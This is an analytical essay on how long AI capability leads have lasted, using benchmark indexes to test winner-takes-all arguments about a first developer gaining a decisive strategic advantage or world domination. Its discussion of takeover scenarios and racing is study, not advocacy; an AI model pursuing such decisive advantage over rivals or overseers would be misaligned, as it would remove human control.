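# How long AI capability leads last, and what that implies for winner-takes-all arguments

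## What winner-takes-all arguments assume about being first

A capability lead in AI is how far one developer or country is ahead of another, measured in months or in points on some scale of what AI systems can do. Companies care about leads for commercial reasons, but some writers and officials also believe that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI could stay ahead of everyone else and use that position to gain lasting, perhaps permanent, control over rivals. This winner-takes-all assumption underlies many calls to build faster, keep chips away from competitors and distrust any agreement to slow down. Part of it can be checked, because AI developers have been publicly overtaking one another for some years.

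The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that anyone has reached at a given date. Unless stated otherwise, it refers to publicly released models, since those are the ones outsiders can test. A developer behind the frontier is a follower. A fast follower gets there soon after the leader, usually at lower cost, by using what the leader has revealed. Compute is the processing power that developers need to train models, run them and do experiments. A closed model is one that customers can use only by sending requests to the developer's service. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published the trained parameters (the "weights"). Distillation means training one model on the outputs or judgements of a stronger one. Diffusion is any flow of methods, outputs, weights or staff from a leader to others.

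### The argument in six premises

Laid out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The long-run future holds enormous value.
2. Advanced AI may settle who shapes that future.
3. The first developer of such AI will be ahead of everyone else when it arrives.
4. That lead will last, or grow.
5. The leader can turn its lead into control over rivals.
6. So small gains in speed now matter a great deal.

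The record on AI leads directly tests only premise 4, that the lead lasts, by showing whether followers have caught up. It partly tests premise 5, that a lead becomes control, by showing what past leaders managed to do with their advantage. That test is only partial because nobody has yet held a lead in the kind of AI the argument is about.

Advocates rarely separate the steps. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, complains that people debate whether the United States should race without examining the underlying assumptions. He distinguishes four claims: that AI could in principle give a superpower world-dominating power, that it would be good for the United States to hold such power, that the country can get it soon enough to justify the investment, and that racing remains its best option even after rivals react. The second and fourth claims don't appear in the list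 above, but the argument needs both, because advocates don't want a victory in which their side provokes a war or loses control of its own system.

### The lightcone, and why its size is not a reason to hurry

Writers in this debate often call the prize "the lightcone". In physics, the future light cone of a given place and moment is the region of space and time that anything starting there could reach, since nothing travels faster than light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that because the expansion of space is accelerating, light leaving Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years, which is still about 20 billion galaxies.

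The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to estimate what a region like this might be worth, using only our own part of it, the Virgo Supercluster, which has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If 10<sup>10</sup> people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at once, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10<sup>13</sup> possible lives. If people could exist as computer simulations, the loss would rise to 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second, though the exact numbers hardly matter.

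Bostrom concluded from this argument that reducing existential risk matters far more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause is a matter of years or decades. An existential catastrophe, which wipes out humanity's descendants or permanently cripples their prospects, could lose nearly everything. Bostrom calculated that cutting that risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's later estimate that each year of waiting shrinks the reachable universe by about one part in 5 billion is consistent with this conclusion. Safety therefore comes first for anyone who accepts premise 1, except people who care mainly about those already alive. Bostrom allowed that they have to trade speed against safety, since the living may die before the benefits arrive.

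The value of the future can't by itself justify racing, because the future is just as large whoever controls it. The case for hurrying also requires believing that somebody else will otherwise take control, use the future much worse, and be impossible to dislodge afterwards. Premises 2 to 5 supply these assumptions.

### The length of the takeoff against the lag between rivals

The classic treatment of those middle premises is chapter 5 of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom asks there whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", his term for a technological lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination". A project with that advantage might go on to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. (A singleton need not be a tyranny. A world democracy would count.)

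He compares the length of the takeoff with the lag between the leading project and its nearest rival. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to strong superintelligence, meaning far beyond the combined abilities of all humanity. If it lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, with none ever far enough ahead to dictate terms. If it lasts months to a few years, he thinks either outcome is possible.

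How much a six-month lead matters depends on how long takeoff lasts. In a ten-year takeoff, the follower is nine and a half years into the process when the leader finishes, and if progress is steady it has covered 95% of the distance. The leader has a somewhat better system for a while. In a ten-week takeoff, the leader finishes in week 10 and the follower doesn't begin until about week 26. For about sixteen weeks, the leader has a superintelligence while its rivals' AI hasn't yet reached human level.

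For typical lags Bostrom went to the twentieth century, and to six technologies that the superpowers regarded as strategically important.

| Technology | First | Nearest follower | Lag (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
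| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

These lags depend on definitions. For example, counting the bomb with some fusion reactions that the Soviet Union tested in 1953 would cut the fusion lag to under a year. Bostrom describes lags of a few months to a few years as typical. The average is a little over two years, but none is close to that. Three are under five months, and three are three years or more. The lags also measure only how long the nearest follower took. China, for example, didn't test a fission bomb until 1964 or put a person in orbit until 2003.

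Bostrom's table is limited evidence about AI because the sample is tiny and every entry is a piece of heavy engineering. He thought that mathematical inventions and large software projects might be closer to the case. His one good mathematical example is from modern cryptography, where academics published two central ideas in 1976 and 1978, several years after British government cryptographers had found them and kept them secret. He found no clear lags for software, because products arrive in increments and are hard to compare. He also noticed that the followers in his table often had help from espionage and public information, and that seeing a thing done encourages others to try. All of that applies to AI, which also doesn't require developers to produce a material like enriched uranium. There was hardly any data on lags between AI developers in 2014, but the data available now is much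 better evidence on premise 4 than the table is.

Dividing the lag by the length of the takeoff gives only a rough estimate, though, because progress during a takeoff may not be steady. In Bostrom's example of a one-year takeoff and a six-month lead, the two projects overlap for half the time. Suppose the leader takes nine months to reach what he calls the crossover, the point after which the AI's own work drives most of its further improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader then finishes in month 12, three months before the follower reaches its own crossover. On Bostrom's account, this makes a modest-looking lead decisive, even though the follower never slowed down. The result depends on how sharply progress speeds up once AI does the research, which is a separate question from how long leads have lasted so far.

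One objection to winner-takes-all arguments is that technologies normally spread. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised it in a guest passage in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter. He argued that a small group with a technical edge still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and that it usually sells or leases its technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. He thought a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, and considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

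The result depends on the budget, and budgets have grown. A project spending a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold jump to reach the same scale, which is still enormous but much less absurd. His point about the burden of proof still holds. Anyone who expects AI to produce a single winner needs to explain why it would behave unlike nearly every earlier technology. KatjaGrace complicates premise 5 by noting that an AI could be more capable than the rest of humanity combined and still give nobody a decisive advantage, if many parties each control copies of it.

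### The racing case since 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the influential recent version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence will give its holders complete dominance over those without it, so the United States and its allies must reach it before China. He fears that if they lose, a dictator with obedient robotic soldiers and police might never be overthrown, whereas past dictatorships eventually fell to coups, revolts or foreign armies.

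Aschenbrenner bases his estimate of what a lead is worth on the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with perhaps a 20- to 30-year advantage in military technology destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground campaign and lost 292 people. He expects automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would amount to 20 or 30 years of technology, the same gap as in the Gulf War. By the same arithmetic, a two-month lead would amount to less than two years of technology, which hardly anyone would call decisive. His case for shorter leads explicitly depends on a stronger assumption, that the intelligence explosion is rapid. If it is, he writes, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months would then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

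Aschenbrenner does not predict that the American lead will last. He thought security at American AI companies was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or the finished model. He treats premise 4 as closer to a demand than a forecast, arguing that the labs must be locked down so that the lead lasts. He also wants the lead for a reason that has little to do with domination. He argues that a country could stop for six months to make its systems safe if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead.

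Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a more cautious argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay in favor of keeping advanced chips out of China. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. He called it unclear whether that would last, and claimed only that it was possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", since AI can help to build better AI. He also thought AI capability alone would not determine which country came out ahead. Even if the two were level in AI, China might gain an advantage by directing more talent and money to military uses and by drawing on its industrial base.

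Mateusz dates the rise of the idea to 2024, and notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence.

The conclusion that small gains in speed matter greatly has a formal counterpart. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states that compete to deploy a powerful and dangerous military technology, each trading safety against performance. They call a race more decisive when a small performance lead gives a larger chance of victory, and they find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. So if premise 6 is right, it is a reason to race, but also to expect the race to end badly.

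How much extinction risk a country could justify by hurrying to be first depends on how likely a lead is to last. Suppose, for illustration, that hurrying raises a country's chance of being first by 10 percentage points, that a first developer's lead has a 20% chance of lasting, and that a lasting lead has a 25% chance of turning into control. Hurrying then raises the chance that this country, rather than its rival, ends up in control by half a percentage point (10% × 20% × 25%). If a future under the rival is worthless, and a future in which nobody gains control is as good as winning, hurrying stops being worthwhile once it adds about half a percentage point to the risk of extinction. If the lead had an 80% chance of lasting instead, the same hurrying would justify about two percentage points of added risk.

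## How a lead is measured in months

Bostrom could measure the lags in his table because a bomb test or a satellite launch happens on a particular day. AI models improve in increments, and a new one is usually better than its rivals at some tasks and worse at others. Anyone who says a developer is five months behind must first decide what counts as having caught up.

Estimates of a lead start from benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that yield a score. Each benchmark can distinguish between models only for a while, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. The two models an analyst wants to compare have often never been tested on the same benchmark.

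### One scale from many benchmarks

To get round this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Their method resembles item response theory, a branch of statistics that makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. The research group Epoch AI applies it to new results as they come in and publishes the outcome as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula behind it is a logistic curve:

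expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
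|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A gap on a single benchmark is hard to interpret because the same ten-point gain in capability raises the score by 20 percentage points on one test and 47 on the other.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores, without using release dates or developers, so any trend over time comes from the data. But the scores don't determine where the scale starts or how big a point is. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets two models' capabilities by hand, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

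When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that five points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research organization METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time.

Giving each model one number is a large simplification, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge and their prediction errors show. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. A lag in ECI is therefore a lag in general capability, and a developer can be behind on the index while leading in the field it cares about most.

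### From points to months

Epoch AI uses model scores to calculate China's lag behind the United States for each day. It takes the best Chinese model released by that day and finds the last date when the leading American model was no better, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag is the time since that date. It grows by one day each day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops.

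By this method, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap was with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model matched until May 2024.

Models arrive in steps, so it is unclear which date to measure a lag from. On Epoch AI's scores as of September 1, 2026, DeepSeek's R1 (139.7) is clearly better than OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6) and clearly worse than OpenAI's o1 (142.7). When R1 came out in January 2025, o1-mini was four months old and o1 was one month old. R1's lag is therefore four months if measured from the release of o1-mini, the model it had beaten, but one month if measured from the last day on which the best American model was no better than R1. Epoch AI's wording suggests the second method, but its published minimum of four months only makes sense with something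 like the first.

A lead in months can be measured backward or forward. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Anyone can calculate the backward-looking gap from released models, but the forward-looking gap is a forecast until the follower reaches that level, because it depends on how fast the follower improves. The two gaps are equal if both sides advance at the same steady rate, and the forward-looking gap is longer if the follower is slower.

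Winner-takes-all arguments mostly concern the forward-looking gap, which is how long rivals would take to match what the leader has just built. However, nearly all published figures are backward-looking.

### Kimi K3: from one month to eleven

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, whose benchmark results revived the claim that China had caught up with the US. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the independent analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated the gap in several ways.

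| Kind of gap | Scale | Method | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | Artificial Analysis index | Nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Backward-looking | Artificial Analysis index | Fitted trend lines | 2.9 |
| Backward-looking | Preliminary ECI | Nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Backward-looking | Preliminary ECI | Fitted trend lines | 6.1 |
| Forward-looking, to Mythos Preview | Preliminary ECI | Moonshot's own trend | 8.6 |
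| Forward-looking, to Mythos Preview | Preliminary ECI | Trend of leading Chinese models | 11.0 |

The first row uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 a score of 57, which put it third, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 came out 49 days after Opus 4.8 and 37 days after Fable 5, which gives the 1.6 and 1.2 months in that row.

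scaling01 prefers the ECI because somebody at Artificial Analysis has to choose the weights, and 58% of the weight falls on agent tasks and fairly short coding problems. The ECI works out from the data how hard and how informative each test is. That seems right for judging general capability, although the other index may be closer to everyday usefulness. The choice of index matters for forecasts too. If the trends continue, Chinese models overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, and on the ECI they never do.

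In the ECI rows, Kimi K3 scores between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from February 5 and GPT-5.4 Pro from March 5. The lead is 5.3 months if Kimi K3 is matched with GPT-5.3 Codex, the model just below it, and 4.4 months if it is matched with GPT-5.4 Pro, the model just above. Trend lines avoid that choice by smoothing over individual releases, but they also hide any sudden change of pace.

Epoch AI has revised Kimi K3's score from a preliminary 155.5 to 157.3, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. The new score is still between those of the same two OpenAI models, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months does not change. On Epoch AI's own trend line, the frontier passed 157.3 around February 10, which also gives about five months. The revision matters more for the argument that Kimi K3 was unexceptional. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, pointed out that the preliminary score lay exactly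 on the existing Chinese trend. The published score is 1.8 points higher than the preliminary one, or about a month and a half of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

The forward-looking rows are less certain because Epoch AI had no score for their target, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 as part of its Glasswing project. scaling01 estimated the score at 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166, by converting a score from Anthropic's own version of the index. If the true figure is 158, Kimi K3 was already within one point of it in July. If it is 161, Moonshot's trend reaches that level in late December 2026 and the overall Chinese trend reaches it in March 2027.

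Those forecasts count from the public launch on April 7. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of the model since February 24, and counting from that date would add about six weeks. Using the higher published score for Kimi K3 would probably shorten the forecasts somewhat, because it makes the Chinese trend steeper.

Estimates of the gap for a single model range from one month to eleven. Most of that spread comes from the choice of index and whether the gap is measured backward or forward in time. For general capability, the backward-looking estimate is fairly stable at around five months.

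### Why eight points became four months

A second published lag looks inconsistent at first with the frontier's rate of progress. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average eight ECI points behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026, and reported this as a lag of four months. But Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points takes about seven months. Epoch AI likens the eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

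Most of the difference comes from a lenient rule for ties. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI refits the index many times on random resamples of the data. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of those refits. An open model can therefore count as level with a closed one even when it is probably worse.

If the difference between two scores had a standard error of 1.5 points, a model 2.4 points behind would still score higher in about 5% of refits. Under the rule, a model could therefore count as having caught up while still about two months behind. If Epoch AI instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

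The remaining month or so probably comes from the steps between releases and from Epoch AI having fitted the 14-point trend to a later set of scores. In an earlier estimate with the same mismatch, Epoch AI reported about seven points as three months.

Four months is best read as a low estimate of the lead, one that resolves uncertainty in the follower's favor. Six or seven months is a better central estimate.

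The same lag in months also means a bigger gap in points when progress is faster. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the frontier gained about 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag equaled 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, the same lag equals about eight. A follower can therefore stay the same number of months behind while the capability gap more than doubles.

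### What a 2.7% lead means

Percentages are a worse way to describe a lead than months. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, described the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026.

The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores similar to chess Elo ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower score.

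Only the difference between two Elo scores has a meaning. It gives the stronger side's expected win rate:

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−39/400</sup>) ≈ 0.56

Voters can be expected to prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. Expressing the lead as a percentage of the scores is meaningless, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model, the scores would be 503 and 464 and the lead would become 8.4%. If it added 1,000, the lead would be 1.6%. The expected win rate would still be 56%. The ECI's zero is also arbitrary, so calling Kimi K3 "3% behind" Fable 5 would be just as meaningless.

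The 39-point gap is equivalent to roughly five months of progress. By Stanford HAI's figures, the leading American model's Arena score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. The conversion is imprecise because Arena scores depend on which models are competing and what people ask. But the result is close to the ECI figure for Kimi K3, and it suggests that the gap has not closed.

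Percentage scores on a single test at least have a real zero, but the measured lead then depends on the test. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of front-end web code, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it scored about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models score close to 90%.

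### Where the estimates go wrong

The bias people worry about most is developers tuning their models to the tests. They can train on similar tasks, or let the questions leak into the training data. This distorts the measured lead only if one side does it more, and Epoch AI thinks followers probably do. Open-weight models, which include most of the leading Chinese ones, tend to fall further behind closed models on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public. If followers do tune more, the true gap is larger than the index shows.

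Arena has a similar problem. Stanford HAI describes research showing that developers can privately test several variants of a model on the site, and that training on Arena-style data raises a model's Arena score. Benchmarks can also contain invalid questions. In a review of nine widely used benchmarks, the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% to 42%.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 noted, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cybersecurity or serious mathematics. Epoch AI accepts in its *FAQ* that such selection could bias the ECI. To counter this, it runs some benchmarks itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which publish them whether or not they favor the developer.

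Even without any bias, the scores are too imprecise to settle many disputed leads. Kimi K3's 90% interval is five points wide, which is more than four months of progress at the frontier. If every other model's score is exactly right, Kimi K3 could be 2.8 to 7.1 months behind with the one-point tolerance, depending on where its true score falls in that interval. Another quarter of a point on its published score would have tied it with GPT-5.4 Pro and lowered its estimated lag from 4.4–5.3 months to 2.8–4.4 months.

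The problem is worse among the leading American companies. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the best Anthropic model is less than one point ahead of the best OpenAI model. Both scores have intervals about six points wide, so it is impossible to tell from this data which company is ahead.

Old lags can also change, because Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results come in. The Chinese model that matched GPT-4 in May 2024 was presumably DeepSeek-V2, the only leading Chinese release in the data for that month. In the September 2026 scores, DeepSeek-V2 is 1.6 points below GPT-4, and the first Chinese model within one point of GPT-4 is Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released a month later.

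Noise in the scores probably exaggerates leads. The frontier is the highest of many noisy scores, so the top model is likely to have had some luck. The American side currently has more strong models, so it gets more chances at a lucky score. These measures may also understate leads, because they cover only released models and companies sometimes hold back their best ones.

The index does not measure how much computation a model needs to run. A model that matches the frontier's score but uses several times as much computation has not fully caught up, because its owner can run fewer copies on the same chips. This matters for arguments that a country's strength depends on how many AI workers it can deploy.

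Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. Two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost $0.32 and $0.04 per task but scored lower. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that the model ranked second to Fable 5 on a separate test of long office tasks, but cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

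These prices include whatever profit or loss developers choose to make, so they are only a loose guide to the computation used. scaling01 suspects that American models are still more efficient, and that the gap in months would widen if the indexes included efficiency. The companies publish too little about the size of their models for outsiders to check this.

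## How long leads have lasted among the leading companies

Claims about how long AI leads last often mix up how long a model stays in first place, how long its developer does, and how far behind everyone else is. A company can stay in first place much longer than any one of its models, because it can replace its leading model with a better one. Once it loses first place, it may be a few weeks or more than a year behind.

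### How long one model stays on top

In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI worked out which model had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on each day since OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch AI publishes no scores for models from before 2023, but based on rough estimates, it doubts that any of them led for long.

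These were the six longest leads. The last column follows from the release dates.

| Model | Took the lead | Days on top | Overtaken by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 96 | o1 (OpenAI) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 84 | o1-mini (OpenAI) |
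| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 61 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | June 2025 | 58 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offered two readings of this record. GPT-4 may have been an outlier that rivals needed a year to match, or competition may have become much fiercer since. Fiercer competition explains less than it seems to, because OpenAI itself ended three of the six longest leads by releasing a better model. If a company ships an improvement every two months instead of saving a year's worth for one launch, each of its models will lead only briefly, even if no rival is close. The seven-week median therefore partly reflects how often companies release models.

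Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. In June 2026 it announced that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to the news site ProPakistani. By the time Epoch AI published its analysis of leads, it had refitted the index and GPT-5.5 Pro led again by 0.3 points, so Fable 5's lead no longer appeared in the record. Counting only statistically significant changes would make several leads moderately longer.

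### How long one company stays on top

Joining up consecutive models from the same developer gives a very different picture. Epoch AI's scores and release dates imply this sequence:

| Company in first place | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o1-mini, o1) | September 12, 2024 | March 25, 2025 | 194 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI (o3 to GPT-5 Pro) | April 16, 2025 | November 18, 2025 | 216 |
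| Google (Gemini 3 Pro) | November 18, 2025 | December 11, 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro) | December 11, 2025 | June 9, 2026, or later | at least 180 |

OpenAI was in first place for all but 45 days of the 21 months before Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026. The length of its last run depends on that refit. If Fable 5 was ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, the run ended after six months. Otherwise, it may have lasted almost nine months, until Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September.

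But OpenAI was rarely far ahead during these runs. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and the two models scored within 0.3 points of each other. OpenAI's largest margin in its last run came on April 23, when GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and the best public model from any other company, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 156.3. Anthropic closed that five-point gap in 47 days, although five points is about four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

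Globaia, an organization that charts AI progress, counts 12 times that the lead passed from one company to another between March 2023 and November 2026. Each turn in the lead lasted about three and a half months on average, and GPT-4's long run raises that average.

Customers and investors do not always regard the company with the best model as the leader. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, published a week after GPT-5.5 came out, described OpenAI as looking unstoppable until the fall of 2025, then Google as the company to beat, then Anthropic by spring 2026. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses and had reached its year-end target of $30 billion in annualized revenue eight months early. On the ECI, Google led for 23 days in late 2025, and OpenAI was in first place throughout the months when Anthropic was winning customers. Several business customers told Axios that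 they avoided long commitments to any one model so that they could switch if the lead changed again.

### How far behind the others are

A company in second place might be days or years behind the frontier, so the next table gives each company's smallest and largest lag, in months, behind a straight line fitted to the frontier's ECI scores since April 2024. The data run to February 2026, and a negative number means the company was ahead of the line.

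| Company | Smallest gap (months) | Largest gap (months) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

Anthropic's largest gap (7.1 months) and smallest gap (1.2 months) fall in the same month because it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that month. For a company that keeps producing competitive models, the largest gap mostly reflects how long it waited between releases, so the smallest gap is the better guide to what it can do. Four companies have come within about a month of the line.

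Meta really had fallen behind by April 2025, when its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133, only three points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored more than nine months earlier. Meta then started again with a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 154.6, practically level with the GPT-5.2 Pro that OpenAI had released four months before. Meta had gained more than 21 points in a year, improving about 1.5 times as fast as the frontier, and this one release cut its lag from over 20 months to about four. A company with Meta's money can evidently recover from a very bad year, but Mistral, a French developer with far less money, was still falling further behind when the data ended.

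xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, shows how quickly a late entrant can arrive. Its Grok 4 scored 147.1 in July 2025, the same as OpenAI's o3 from three months earlier. It seems to have got there by spending heavily on compute. Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, give Grok 4 about seven and a half times the training compute of GPT-5, a model that came out a month later and scored three points higher.

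xAI did not stay close. Grok 4.3 Beta, from April 2026, scored 148.9, less than GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier. By September a newer version was competitive again on at least one test. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 67% on a benchmark of business workflows, against 69% for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, and 60% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether the lead grew in late 2026

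Record scores began to rise in bigger steps in the second half of 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-6 Astra 166. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on September 2, according to the Chinese technology reporter 李 (2026) in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, so Fable 5.1 led for about a day. Astra's lead lasted a little over two months at most, because in November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which Globaia lists at 174.

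An eight-point jump is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year, the frontier's average pace since late 2024. Anthropic's lead may be shorter than seven months, though, because rivals will make up eight points sooner if everyone is now improving faster. The lead is lengthening only if rivals take longer to reach 174 than they took to reach earlier records, which nobody can observe until they reach it.

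OpenAI's recent pace does give a rough upper limit on the lead, however. Its best score rose from 154.7 in December 2025 to 166 in early September 2026, or about 15 points a year. At that pace, starting from Astra, OpenAI would reach 174 around March 2027, about four months after Fable 5.2. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes those two models as the top two on the ECI. Any gain GPT-6.2 Astra made over Astra would bring the date forward. Four months would be a longer lead than any single model has had since GPT-4, but shorter than each of OpenAI's three runs.

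The eight points are also uncertain. The scores of 166 and 174 come from different months, and Epoch AI's refits can move old scores by a few points in between. The highest scores are the least certain because few benchmarks are still hard enough to test the best models. For example, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 a score of 161, with an uncertainty range of 158 to 169.

Rankings also differ on which company was ahead. Anthropic lost first place on the ECI but kept it on Artificial Analysis, which initially put GPT-6 Astra five points behind Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in November, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked it first, ahead of Fable 5.2, on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law.

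Which model leads also depends on the subject tested. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took a two-point lead on the general index because of its mathematics score, but it trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. The software score is probably more relevant to arguments about AI speeding up AI research.

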